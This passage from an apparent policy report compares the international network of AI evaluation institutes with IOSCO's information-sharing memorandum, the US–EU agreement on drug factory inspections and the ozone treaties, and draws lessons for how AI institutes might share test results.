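The Network has agreed on test methods and jointly tested available models, but there is no public evidence that it has shared results on unreleased ones. The pilot and the language exercise used models that anyone could download. Seah and colleagues do not name the models in the agent exercise, but three of the four were open and nothing suggests that the fourth was unreleased. In the only documented case of sharing results before a release, Britain sent the United States results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 under a bilateral memorandum.

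Such results would be much harder to share among ten members than between two. A developer that trusts UK AISI to pass a finding to one ally might object to nine recipients, each with its own staff and secrecy laws. One of the nine is the EU's AI Office, which also enforces European rules on general-purpose models, so the developer could be handing evidence to its regulator. The July guidance avoids the problem by leaving out much of the testing that developers are most sensitive about, including attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need specialist expertise, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. The members may cover some of these later.

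Agreement on methods is still useful, but it is mostly simple coordination, which Guzman and Meyer thought non-binding texts could handle well. It is weak evidence that the institutes would trust each other with a developer's secrets.

According to Adan and colleagues, France supplied an internal cyber-security benchmark for the language exercise. In doing so, it accepted the risk of a leak by partners it could not legally hold to account.

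### The missing word "safety"

The members confirmed the new name in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* calls the change a "re-focus" that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's headline was blunter, saying the Network had been "renamed without 'safety'". There has been little open argument about the change, but it can be interpreted in two quite different ways.

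The Network's renaming could mark a retreat from the goals that leaders set in Seoul. They wanted to share information about models' risks and monitor incidents, but the official descriptions of the renamed Network mention neither task. The British announcement connects trust in AI with adoption, jobs and business growth. The joint tests on fraud and cyber-attack have not continued, and the guidance that followed is about measuring capabilities in general, so a company could use all of it to choose a customer-service chatbot.

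The new name could also mean that the Network has narrowed its work to what every member, including the United States, would keep doing. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. NIST wrote that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network, a role that is easier to defend at home if the group is devoted to measurement. No government has publicly said that Washington asked for the new name. Australia, Canada, Japan and Singapore have kept "safety" in their institutes' names. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, from a civil-society project on digital policy, treats the change as a longer-term shift towards rigorous and comparable measurement.

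The second interpretation fits the sequence of events better. The Network had concentrated on methods since the pilot, and there is no public evidence that it ever monitored incidents or exchanged findings on unreleased models, so the new name described what it was already doing. The United States also stayed in the group through a change of government that could easily have ended its membership.

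But the narrowing had a drawback. Before it, members ran the same tests and had to explain their differences. Afterwards they mainly agreed on text, which takes less staff time and exposes fewer disagreements. Nine members had run the agent exercise without the United States, so American reluctance does not explain why joint testing stopped. After Seoul, the members planned further guidance, particularly on agents, the subject of their last joint test. A fourth exercise would test whether ten institutes following the same guidance now get the same results.

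## How securities regulators share information under the IOSCO memorandum

Financial regulators have routinely exchanged confidential information for more than twenty years under an agreement with no legal force, something the AI institutes have yet to show they can do. These regulators belong to the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), founded in 1983. Its members regulate the markets in shares, bonds and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset). It has more than 200 members from over 130 jurisdictions, according to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026).

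IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) sets out the members' "intent" to help each other investigate, and states that it creates no legally binding obligations. A regulator can leave with 30 days' notice. The memorandum is no more legally binding than one between two AI institutes, yet its signatories exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, according to IOSCO's annual report for that year.

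Securities regulators need each other's help because fraudsters can move money across borders, where a regulator's powers mostly stop. Before 2002, regulators relied on agreements between pairs of them. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) had about 25 of these by then, judging by the dates in its *Investigatory assistance and exchange of information*. Linking all 130 regulators that had signed IOSCO's memorandum by the end of 2024 this way would take 8,385 separate agreements.

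### A request in an insider-trading case

Take the invented countries of Arden and Brill again, and suppose somebody buys 200,000 shares in an Arden mining company at $10 each. Three days later a rival offers to take the company over, the price jumps to $14, and the buyer has gained $800,000. Arden's regulator suspects the buyer knew the offer was coming. Its records show that the order came through a broker in Brill, but not who placed it.

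Arden's regulator writes to a contact office that Brill's regulator has named in advance. It must describe the facts and the purpose of its request, say what it wants and why that would help, and identify which of Arden's laws the buyer may have broken. It also passes on anything that could help Brill find the records and mentions any special precautions, such as making sure the broker does not warn the client. A standard form at the back of the memorandum covers these points and practical details, such as the period the records should cover and when Arden needs an answer. If the buyer is about to move the money, Arden can telephone first and confirm in writing.

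Brill's regulator must then be able to get three kinds of material. First, it needs records from the time of the trade that are good enough to reconstruct it, including the movement of money through bank and brokerage accounts. These should show the price, time, amount, account holder and the person at the brokerage who handled the order. Second, if the account belongs to a shell company, the regulator must find out who really owns or controls it. Third, it can take statements from the people involved, under its own procedures. Arden's staff may supply questions and, if Brill's law permits, sit in on the interview. Brill's regulator cannot refuse just because the trade would have been legal in Brill.

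The memorandum also allows Arden to use the records for the investigation it described and for related civil, administrative or criminal proceedings, including public ones. Arden needs Brill's consent to use them for anything else, such as an unrelated tax inquiry. Outside these uses, it keeps the records confidential. If a court orders Arden to hand them over, it tells Brill before complying and claims whatever legal exemptions it can.

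Brill may refuse to help on four grounds:

- helping would break its own law
- it has already started a criminal case against the same people over the same facts, or has finally punished them on the same charges, and Arden cannot show that it is seeking a different kind of penalty
- the request does not follow the memorandum
- refusal is in the public interest or the essential national interest

The last ground for refusal could cover almost anything. The main check on it is that Brill has to give Arden its reasons and discuss them, and a bad excuse is embarrassing if the two deal with each other every month. IOSCO's members wrote the implementing arrangement, including the form, into the memorandum itself. Even the Australia–Canada memorandum, the most detailed of the published AI texts, contains nothing this specific.

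### Checking applicants before they sign

None of this would help Arden if Brill's banking law kept Brill's regulator from seeing the account, so IOSCO checks an applicant's legal powers before letting it sign.

The applicant answers nine questions and attaches the laws that support each answer. The questions include whether it can get bank records, whether it can question people, whether it is allowed to pass the results to a foreign regulator when it has no interest of its own in the case, and which secrecy laws could get in the way. One of seven verification teams, staffed by experts from other regulators, studies the answers and reports to a screening group. The group makes a recommendation to three senior IOSCO chairs, who decide. An applicant can argue its case along the way and ask IOSCO's board to review a rejection. The process usually takes several months, according to IOSCO's *Frequently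 Asked Questions*, a guide for applicants.

The teams check only what the law allows, so an applicant with every necessary power could still be slow or unwilling to use it. According to the guide, the teams are also not experts in the applicant's legislation. But the check removes the most basic cause of failure, which is a partner that signs in good faith and then finds it has no authority to send the file. AI institutes' contracts with developers limit what testers may pass on, so a similar check would require each institute to show which results its contracts allow it to share.

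An applicant that fails learns which powers it lacks. If it promises to seek them, IOSCO lists it separately in Appendix B, and it can apply again once the law has changed. The guide suggests that regulators use the findings to press for legislation at home. A securities regulator may have spent years trying to persuade its finance ministry to grant it access to bank records, and it can now cite a foreign finding that the country falls short of an international standard. The memorandum is not binding, but it works through national laws that bind banks and brokers, and some governments had to change those laws before their regulators could sign.

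### Deadlines and sanctions for members that had not signed

Regulators were slow to sign the memorandum at first. By April 2005, almost three years after it appeared, 54 IOSCO members had applied and only 26 had signed, according to IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents Committee*. The resolution gave the others until 1 January 2010 to sign or formally commit to seeking the powers they lacked. It also made signing a condition of joining IOSCO for most new members.

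In January 2010 IOSCO announced that it had achieved this goal, as Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Completes Global Framework To Fight Against Cross-Border Market Abuse* (2010) reports. But the count included members that had not signed and had only promised to seek a new law, which did not itself help other regulators trace accounts. IOSCO then set a second deadline of 1 January 2013 for these members to apply as full signatories. After the deadline, it published a list of those that still had not signed.

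IOSCO (2014) sets out the penalties that followed, each with a date:

| From | Consequence for members that had not signed |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2013 | They cannot nominate candidates for leadership positions |
| 31 March 2014 | IOSCO asks those already in such positions to step down |
| 30 June 2014 | They lose their places on policy committees |
| 30 September 2014 | They lose their votes |
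| 1 October 2014 | They lose their places on the board's other committees and task forces |

IOSCO also suggested that members take precautions when dealing with firms linked to these jurisdictions, which it described as potential "safe havens for wrong doers" in a release carried by DerivSource. Such precautions could hurt more than losing a vote, because they affect companies that want to raise money abroad. Some members already had them, and Investment Executive cites a requirement that Hong Kong's SFC imposed on overseas companies seeking a listing. Under IOSCO's *Resolution of the Presidents' Committee* (2013), a national regulator can now become a full member only if it has signed the memorandum, though existing members that had not signed kept their status.

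By early 2014, 103 members had signed and 23 had not. It is hard to tell how much the threats contributed, because IOSCO was also offering technical help and many of the members that had not signed were already trying to change their laws. Mondo Visione reports that shortly before, 25 members had not signed, and 20 of them had formally committed to doing so. The deadlines probably helped most when regulators wanted to join and needed their governments to act faster.

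IOSCO has a separate procedure for signatories that stop helping. The signatories jointly monitor how the memorandum works, and any of them can complain about another. Responses range from extra time to comply, through peer review and public notice, to suspension and expulsion. IOSCO's annual report for 2024 names no signatory that has faced any of these, so outsiders cannot judge how credible the threat is. The procedure was apparently still too loose 22 years into the memorandum, since in 2024 IOSCO adopted a handbook that sets time limits for handling complaints and creates a group to make the first decision on each case. That year it also prepared advice on sharing information promptly and volunteering useful information.

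### What the yearly counts show

IOSCO collects figures every year on how often signatories use the memorandum. The earliest and latest figures are from its own reports, including its account of 2022. The 2010 figure is from Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU ten years of enhancing cross border enforcement cooperation*, and the 2021 figure is from its *The IOSCO MMoU 20 years of facilitating cross border enforcement cooperation*. A dash means no figure for that year is at hand.

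| Year | Signatories | Exchanges during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | – | 56 |
| 2005 (April) | 26 | – |
| 2006 | – | 526 |
| 2010 | – | More than 1,600 |
| 2014 | 103 | – |
| 2021 | – | 5,532 |
| 2022 | 129 | 5,567 |
| 2024 | 130 | 6,359 |

IOSCO's 2026 work programme reports 131 signatories to the memorandum, and Belize joined in May 2026, which probably makes 132. IOSCO calls its yearly information-sharing figures "requests" in some publications and "exchanges" in others, but it appears to be counting the same thing, because its numbers for 2006 are close (520 and 526). The later figures include use of the enhanced memorandum that followed.

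The growth comes partly from more exchanges per signatory. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of signatories rose by one while annual exchanges rose by 14%, to an average of about 49 per signatory. Growth has been uneven, though. The running totals, 51,458 by the end of 2022 and about 63,000 by the end of 2024, imply only about 5,200 exchanges in 2023, so use seems to have been flat for a few years before it rose again.

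A count of 6,000 exchanges is good evidence of routine use, the first of the five signs of sustained cooperation, because regulators would not arrange that many just for a summit. It is weaker evidence of success, because a request for one client's name counts the same as help with a three-year fraud case, and the count doesn't show how many answers came late or not at all. Some of the exchanges would also have happened under the older agreements between pairs of regulators. Still, a yearly count would reveal a decline, and the AI institutes publish nothing comparable. The totals that CAISI and UK AISI have given measure testing and don't show how often one institute sent the other a result.

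### The enhanced memorandum

By the mid-2010s, the 2002 memorandum was becoming outdated. It covered bank and trading records, but much of the evidence in insider-trading cases is now in telephone logs and messages. IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016) cites changes in technology, growing connections between markets and the lessons of the global financial crisis as reasons for the update. Like the 2002 memorandum, it is non-binding. IOSCO began accepting applications to sign it in April 2017.

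In the invented case, the enhanced version would let Arden ask Brill to:

- compel the buyer to attend an interview
- freeze the $800,000, or at least help Arden use Brill's legal procedures to freeze it
- supply auditors' working papers, if the suspicion extended to the company's accounts
- supply telephone and internet subscriber records, which might show that the buyer rang one of the company's directors the night before the trade
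- supply the broker's recordings of its calls with the client

Brill would also have seven working days to acknowledge the request and name a contact person, and another seven to respond whenever Arden asked for a progress report. The 2002 text sets no such time limits. Signatories that cannot supply the telephone and internet material or the recordings can still join on a second list and cooperate under the other provisions.

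Few regulators have signed IOSCO's enhanced memorandum. Thirty-two jurisdictions had applied by the end of 2024. In May 2025 Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 existing signatories, according to Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*, bringing the total to 30 in eight years. On the SFC's list, Spain is the only European Union member that has signed, and the French, German and Japanese regulators have not. Because uptake was slow, IOSCO set up a working group to find out why, and it reports that applications have increased as a result.

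Many more regulators have signed the 2002 memorandum than the later one, and legal status cannot explain the difference because it is the same for both. One likely reason is that legislators are more reluctant to let a securities regulator collect telephone records than trading records, especially for a foreign regulator. European privacy law may add to the difficulty. IOSCO already had to support a separate arrangement in 2019 so that European regulators could keep sending personal data to regulators elsewhere. Another reason may be that members lose little by waiting, because the 2002 memorandum remains in force and IOSCO has so far encouraged members to sign the later one rather than setting deadlines and taking away votes.

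### Verdier's criticism

In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), the law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier argues that networks of regulators work best when their members' interests already align, and he doubts they can do much otherwise. Regulators answer to politicians and interest groups at home, he argues, and their networks have few ways to settle conflicts over who gains and who loses, or to catch and punish members that break their word.

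Much of the IOSCO case supports him. Almost every regulator sometimes needs evidence from abroad, so each has a reason to help others in the hope of getting help later. IOSCO's guide notes that many jurisdictions consider a requester's own willingness to cooperate when deciding whether to help. The memorandum does not require anyone to change which trades are legal or how much capital a bank must hold, subjects on which one country's gain may be another's loss. The guide also describes the memorandum's provisions as a compilation of resolutions and agreements that members had already adopted. Where the text leaves room for real conflict, a regulator may refuse a request in the national interest.

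But members' interests did not all align at the start. A financial centre that attracts clients by promising discretion loses some of them when its regulator starts naming account owners to foreign investigators. The SFC's list of signatories nevertheless includes the Cayman Islands, Liechtenstein, Monaco, Panama and Switzerland, all of which had to convince IOSCO that secrecy laws would not stop them from helping. Verdier was also writing four years before IOSCO began to take away votes and committee seats, the kind of enforcement he thought such networks lacked. These penalties changed some members' interests by making staying out less attractive.

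The IOSCO network had help in getting countries to change their disclosure laws. After the financial crisis of 2008, the G20 governments threatened financial centres with sanctions over bank secrecy, mainly because of tax evasion, which would have made it much easier for regulators there to get new disclosure laws passed. The network may have specified the legal changes while powerful governments supplied most of the pressure. That would fit a milder version of Verdier's argument, in which networks need either compatible interests or large states willing to make the others comply. The slow uptake of the enhanced memorandum also fits, since no comparable campaign has pushed governments to let securities regulators share telephone records.

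A harder test is whether regulators still answer each other's requests when their governments are enemies. The SFC's list includes the central bank of Russia, the regulators of Iran and Syria, and the two American regulators. IOSCO's published totals do not break the exchanges down by pair, so they cannot show whether the Russian central bank would answer an American request. The total could rise every year even if some signatories did not cooperate with each other.

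## How the US–EU agreement on drug factory inspections was left unused and then revived

The IOSCO memorandum works without legal force. In 1998, the United States and the European Community, now part of the European Union, made a legally binding agreement on drug factory inspections, but it went largely unused for 19 years.

The agreement relies on mutual recognition, in which each side accepts the other's checks in place of its own. This requires more trust than sharing information, because a regulator that stops sending its own inspectors depends on the competence of the other side's. The two sides' rules and procedures can differ, as long as each is confident that the other's checks are good enough.

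The two sides signed the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* in May 1998, and it took effect that December. One of its six annexes covers good manufacturing practice, the rules meant to ensure that every batch of a medicine has the right strength and purity. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects drug factories. In Europe, each country has its own inspectors, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) coordinates them.

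Suppose a factory in Spain sells tablets in both the EU and the US. Spanish inspectors visit it, and FDA staff may fly in the same year to check much the same things. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) confirms that this sometimes happened even at factories with strong records. Under the annex, the FDA would instead ask for the Spanish report, receive it within 60 days and "normally" endorse it. The FDA could ask questions if the report was inconsistent or patients had received defective tablets, and could still send its own inspectors if the answers were unsatisfactory. Both sides also kept the right to block or recall any medicine they considered unsafe.

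### A binding promise with a condition attached

The AI memoranda record what institutes "intend" to do, whereas the US–EU agreement says each side "shall" accept the other's results. But for medicines, this obligation applied only after a three-year transition period, during which each side would judge whether the other's inspectors were equivalent to its own, a judgement the annex calls its "cornerstone".

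Negotiators had postponed the hardest question. The FDA's *Mutual Recognition of Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practice Inspection Reports* (1998) explains that early discussions had not included a transition period, and that accepting one was one of the keys to moving the talks forward. The FDA had worried that the early drafts would not protect American patients well enough. The two sides had also not agreed on what good manufacturing practice meant, and the annex prints two definitions with a note that the parties will "revisit these concepts".

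The annex lists about 30 criteria for equivalence, such as "appropriate staffing and resources" and "accountability of the regulatory authority", but sets no minimum level for any of them. Public Citizen (2000), an American consumer group, called the criteria "strikingly vague". It complained that one criterion was whether a regulator had the authority to inspect factories, when what mattered was whether it used that authority. The parties also promised to complete the assessment only as quickly as their resources allowed, so a regulator that made little progress could plausibly claim to be keeping that promise.

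### Why the transition ended without a result

In August 1999, eight months into the transition, Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *Mutual Recognition Agreement* that the FDA had a plan and a timetable but had not worked out how to apply the criteria. Officials had not identified which features of the American system a European one needed to have, and they expected the assessment teams to decide this as they went along.

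The FDA estimated that the work would take about $10 million and 125 staff-years through the end of the first year of operation. It would have to spend about $8 million of this before it could rely on any European report. The agency had to pay the start-up costs from its existing budget.

The transition period ended on 30 November 2001 with the annex still not in operation. Almost three years later, the European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004) reported "little activity" since that date. The Europeans had repeatedly asked the FDA for a programme to evaluate their inspectorates, most recently in March 2003, and the request still seemed to be under consideration. Nobody had formally extended the transition. The only thing running was a system for the two sides to warn each other about dangerous medicines.

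The Commission was not a neutral observer, but its account fits the GAO's earlier findings. The EU's other agreements also suggest that the main problem was on the American side. The EU signed a similar agreement with Canada four days before the American one. Its transition period was planned to last 18 months and overran by more than two and a half years, but the parties extended it, finished the work and began relying on each other's inspections in February 2003. By October 2004 the EU's agreements with Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and Japan were also operating. The form of the agreement and the number of European inspectorates are therefore unlikely to explain why the American agreement failed.

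This was the kind of incomplete treaty that Baxter had described, because nobody could force the FDA to finish its assessment. The United States had not clearly broken its promise to accept European inspections, because that promise had not yet taken effect. Regular meetings didn't solve the problem. The agreement's joint committee had met nine times by March 2003, and the Europeans repeated their request at the ninth meeting.

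### How the regulators revived the annex

The revival began with smaller forms of cooperation. In 2003 the FDA and its European counterparts agreed on confidentiality arrangements for exchanging unpublished information. American law still required the FDA to get a company's written consent before sharing its trade secrets with a foreign government. Inspection reports often contain such secrets, because they describe how a factory makes its products. The two sides also ran pilot projects on inspections, which the EMA says helped the later agreement.

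In 2012 Congress changed the law to let the FDA share certain trade secrets from inspections without the company's consent. The FDA must first certify that the foreign government has the "authority and demonstrated ability" to protect them, and then get a written promise of confidentiality. This resembles IOSCO's screening of new signatories, except that the FDA also considers whether the partner has actually kept secrets.

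In May 2014 the FDA and EMA began evaluating each other's methods of inspecting factories, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *US and EU Agree on Mutual Recognition of Drug Manufacturing Inspections*. That September the EU invited the FDA to observe its internal audits of national inspectorates.

In the case of Spain, the process would work like this:

1. European auditors assess the Spanish inspectorate while FDA staff observe. They use 78 indicators from a programme developed by an international group of more than 50 medicines regulators.
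2. The auditors and FDA staff accompany Spanish inspectors to a factory and see how they inspect it.
3. The FDA separately examines Spain's laws, its rules on conflicts of interest, inspectors' training records and a sample of their reports.
4. The FDA decides whether Spain is "capable", and for which kinds of medicine.

In March 2017 the EU-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 1/2017* (2017) replaced the old annex. The EU would still assess whether the FDA was equivalent, but the FDA would now assess whether each European authority was capable. A capable authority needs adequate staff, trained inspectors and the power to act against bad factories, but its procedures need not match the FDA's.

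The new annex also set a schedule for the FDA to complete at least eight countries' assessments by November 2017, according to Arnold & Porter's *Impact of the EU-US MRA for GMPs* (2017). The FDA met that target with Austria, Britain, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain and Sweden. CHEManager's *EU and US Mutual Recognition Pact Begins* gives 15 July 2019 as the deadline for the rest. Judging by the dates in the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), the FDA had recognised 20 of the 28 countries by the end of 2018. It recognised the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019, four days before the deadline and more than 20 years after the agreement took effect.

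Some of these approvals were narrow. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, Slovakia's approval covered only factories that make a single chemically synthesised active ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. Malta's excluded sterile medicines, such as injections. Partial recognition let the FDA complete the list without claiming that every inspectorate could inspect every kind of factory.

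| | Annex of 1998 | Annex of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's standard for European inspectors | Equivalence, on about 30 loosely worded criteria | Capability, with 78 indicators used in the audits |
| FDA's evidence | Planned its own document reviews and visits | Observed European audits, then made its own assessment |
| Trade secrets in FDA reports | Company's consent needed | Can be shared with certified governments |
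| Timetable | One date for everything, November 2001 | Eight countries by November 2017, all by July 2019 |
| Inspections | Before and after approval of a medicine | In practice, routine checks of factories |

The last row shows that the revived agreement covers less than the original, since it does not yet include inspections before approval. These are harder to delegate because they check a particular application, including whether the company's data are genuine. The FDA (2023) intends to share them too, but only after both sides have studied each other's programmes.

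### What the inspection numbers show

The FDA did many of its inspections in Europe before the revival. Pink Sheet's undated article *FDA Mutual Reliance With EU On Inspections Is Slow Going* reported that Europe accounted for over 40% of the agency's inspections, although the agency accepted that it needed to spend the inspection money elsewhere. The figure presumably covers only inspections abroad, since the FDA did more inspections at home than abroad until 2015.

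The FDA now records how many inspections fall under its separate mutual recognition agreements with the EU, Britain and Switzerland. There were 144 in the 2022 fiscal year, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. RAPS's *FDA's drug quality report notes significant uptick* gives 190 for 2023 and a record 198 for 2024. (It gives 44 for 2022, which looks like a misprint.) For comparison, the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives 540 foreign inspections for 2024.

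These numbers suggest routine use, but they don't measure how many FDA visits to Europe the agreement prevented, and a fall in visits could have several causes. The agency's foreign inspections had already fallen by about 10% between 2016 and 2018, when many European countries were still waiting for recognition. By 2018, China and India accounted for 43% of foreign inspections, according to the GAO's *Drug Safety* (2020). The pandemic then disrupted inspections everywhere. In 2024 the GAO found that the FDA's total inspections in 2023, at home and abroad, were still 36% below those of an earlier year.

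The two sides kept extending the arrangement under both President Biden and President Trump, which is better evidence of sustained cooperation. They added veterinary medicines in May 2023, when the FDA recognised 16 countries' inspectorates, and the FDA finished assessing the others in May 2026. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries, such as India. The working arrangement still excludes vaccines and plasma-derived medicines. When Britain left the EU, it moved to its own agreement with the United States.

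The FDA has also begun to report publicly on how it uses the agreements. Its *Animal Drug User Fee Act Performance* commits the agency to publishing quarterly figures on how often it uses them to decide whether to inspect a factory before approving an animal medicine.

### Which changes mattered

The prospect of savings had existed from the start, so it cannot alone explain the revival. The FDA first discussed an agreement with the Commission in 1988, partly to make better use of its limited number of inspectors. The FDA official Mark Abdoo wrote in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019) that the potential benefits "seemed obvious" when the two sides began discussing mutual recognition. But the assessments would cost money immediately, while the savings would come later. As more production moved to China and India, unnecessary inspections of good European factories also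 became harder to justify.

The new power to share trade secrets let the FDA send complete reports to Europe. It did not resolve the dispute that stopped work in 2001, which was over the FDA's assessment of European inspectors. But it was probably still essential to the revival, because the Europeans would have gained much less from reports with important parts missing.

Observed audits addressed the earlier failure more directly. In 1999 the FDA had no method for applying the criteria and would have had to assess each country largely through its own reviews and visits. By joining audits the EU was already carrying out, the FDA got a tested method and shared some of the work. Its staff could also see whether inspectors followed their manuals.

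The 1998 annex also had a deadline, so a deadline alone was not enough. The 2017 schedule was more realistic, because the FDA had by then been observing audits for two and a half years, and it included an early target. Companies also had a reason to want the slowest cases completed, because European importers could stop retesting American medicines only once the FDA had recognised every EU country. The deadline probably sped up the work, since the FDA recognised four countries, including Germany, in the last five weeks before the deadline.

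It is impossible to tell from one case how much each change contributed, but the steps came in a different order the second time. In 1998, governments promised to rely on each other's inspections and left the regulators to work out how. For the 2017 annex, the regulators tried out the assessment before the two sides set dates for completing it.

### What AI institutes could copy

Observing each other's tests would be the easiest step to copy. A CAISI tester could spend two weeks watching UK AISI prepare, run and score a test on an openly available model, and a British tester could later do the same in America. Neither visit would need a developer's permission. The Network's joint exercises compared methods and results, but an observer would also see how staff deal with a broken tool or a doubtful score. If the visits went well, the institutes could recognise each other's work one subject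 at a time, setting dates for each, as the FDA did with narrow approvals.

Sharing confidential results would be harder. Congress could remove drug companies' veto because a company cannot easily refuse inspections and still sell its medicines. AI developers give CAISI and UK AISI access voluntarily, so they might withdraw it if a law overrode their contracts. It would be more practical for developers to agree in advance to a contract clause that lets an institute share results with named partners that have shown they can protect secrets. The FDA's two conditions could serve as a model for that clause.

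The comparison is weaker for relying on each other's results. Even though factory inspectors had established rules and a common audit programme, the observed audits and assessments took almost five years. AI test methods can change several times in that period. An institute that was good at testing chatbots in 2024 might be poor at testing agents two years later, so any recognition would have to expire quickly. A second test is also more useful when methods are immature. Britain and the United States got opposite cyber-security results in late 2024, and nobody would have noticed the disagreement if one had accepted the other's report.

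The savings would also be less certain for AI institutes. Drug regulators must oversee factories whether or not they have a partner, so accepting a foreign report frees inspectors for other work. No law requires developers to submit their models to CAISI or UK AISI, and an institute short of staff can test fewer models.

Finally, an exchange between AI institutes would be less equal than the drug agreement, in which both sides have factories that supply the other's patients. Among the sites supplying the American market in 2023, The FDA Group counted 2,009 in the United States, 195 in Germany and 151 in Italy. If each AI institute tested its own country's models, CAISI would test most of the leading ones and get little from Britain in return. It would be fairer to divide the work by subject, much as CAISI and UK AISI did when they worked with OpenAI in 2025. That split would have been a modest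 form of mutual recognition if each institute had been able to rely on the other's findings.

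## Ozone and biological weapons treaties and their later protocols

The US–EU agreement on drug inspections was legally binding, but it went largely unused until the regulators had worked out how to carry it out. Two much larger treaties, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, also bind their parties but left out the detailed measures needed to make them effective. Governments added such measures to the ozone treaty within 30 months, but they have been trying to add them to the biological weapons treaty for more than 30 years.

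### The ozone convention of 1985

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, drift up to the ozone layer and break apart in sunlight. The chlorine they release destroys ozone.

Governments met in Vienna in March 1985 but could not agree on limits for CFCs. Each side proposed a rule that would require little change at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in spray cans, which most of them had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and it already had plenty of unused capacity.

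The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (Centre for International Law, 1985) sets no limits. It commits the parties to research the ozone layer, observe it systematically and send their data to world data centres. They must also control activities "should it be found" that these harm ozone, but only as far as their means allow. The convention doesn't specify who makes that finding.

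The Vienna Convention on ozone provides for continued work through a conference of the parties, which meets regularly to review the science and can adopt protocols if the secretariat circulates the draft six months in advance. Changes to the technical annexes take effect after six months for every party that does not object. To protect trade secrets, a body that receives confidential information must combine it with other data before sharing it with all parties. AI institutes could use a similar rule to pool test results without exposing any one developer.

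The most useful decision in Vienna, made in a separate resolution, was to ask the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a CFC protocol and to call a conference to adopt one, if possible in 1987. Among the published AI agreements, only the Australia–Canada memorandum sets a date for its next document.

### What the Montreal Protocol added

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze the production and consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, and required cuts of 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. It also froze three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals had ten more years to comply. The original text (EUR-Lex, *Montreal Protocol*) allowed producers to exceed the 50% limit by up to 15% of their 1986 output, partly to supply those countries.

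The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until its members accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the substances it controlled, according to the treaty record published by Qanoon, an Omani legal database. So no country had to make cuts while most of the market remained outside the treaty.

Half was too small a cut to save the ozone layer, but the parties could tighten the limits without negotiating or ratifying a new treaty. The procedure, in the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, works as follows:

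1. The secretariat sends a proposed change to all parties at least six months before a meeting.
2. The parties try to agree by consensus.
3. If they cannot, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide. The protocol has also always required some further test of support. Since the early 1990s this has been a majority among both the developing and the industrialised countries.
4. The decision binds every party, including any that voted against it, normally six months after official notice.

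The parties first used the procedure in London on 29 June 1990, and the change took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). It required industrialised countries to stop using CFCs by 2000. In 1992 the parties moved the deadline up to 1996. Some adjustments are small, such as one in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* that lowers a limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a less harmful substitute for CFCs, by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight". The procedure applies only to chemicals already on the list. Adding a new one takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

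Developing countries had little reason to join the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and China and India stayed out. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. If a refrigerator factory needed a $2 million production line for a new coolant, but would have spent $500,000 on replacing old equipment anyway, the fund would pay roughly the other $1.5 million. A committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from industrialised countries approves the projects, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry them out. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion.

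The protocol also gave countries a commercial reason to join. Parties had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, and later restrictions covered products such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these bans by proving that it kept to the protocol's limits. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

Governments' reports to the UN Environment Programme imply that the world now uses about 98% less of the controlled substances than in 1990. Air samples, which provide an independent check, show that chlorine from these substances in the lower atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s and had fallen by a little over a tenth by 2020. This fall is much smaller than the cut in use because CFCs last for decades in the air. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by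 about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

Air samples have also exposed cheating. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Scientists later used further measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell quickly. Scientific observation became the best check on the protocol, although the Vienna duty to observe the atmosphere had looked weak in 1985.

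### Why the protocol came so quickly

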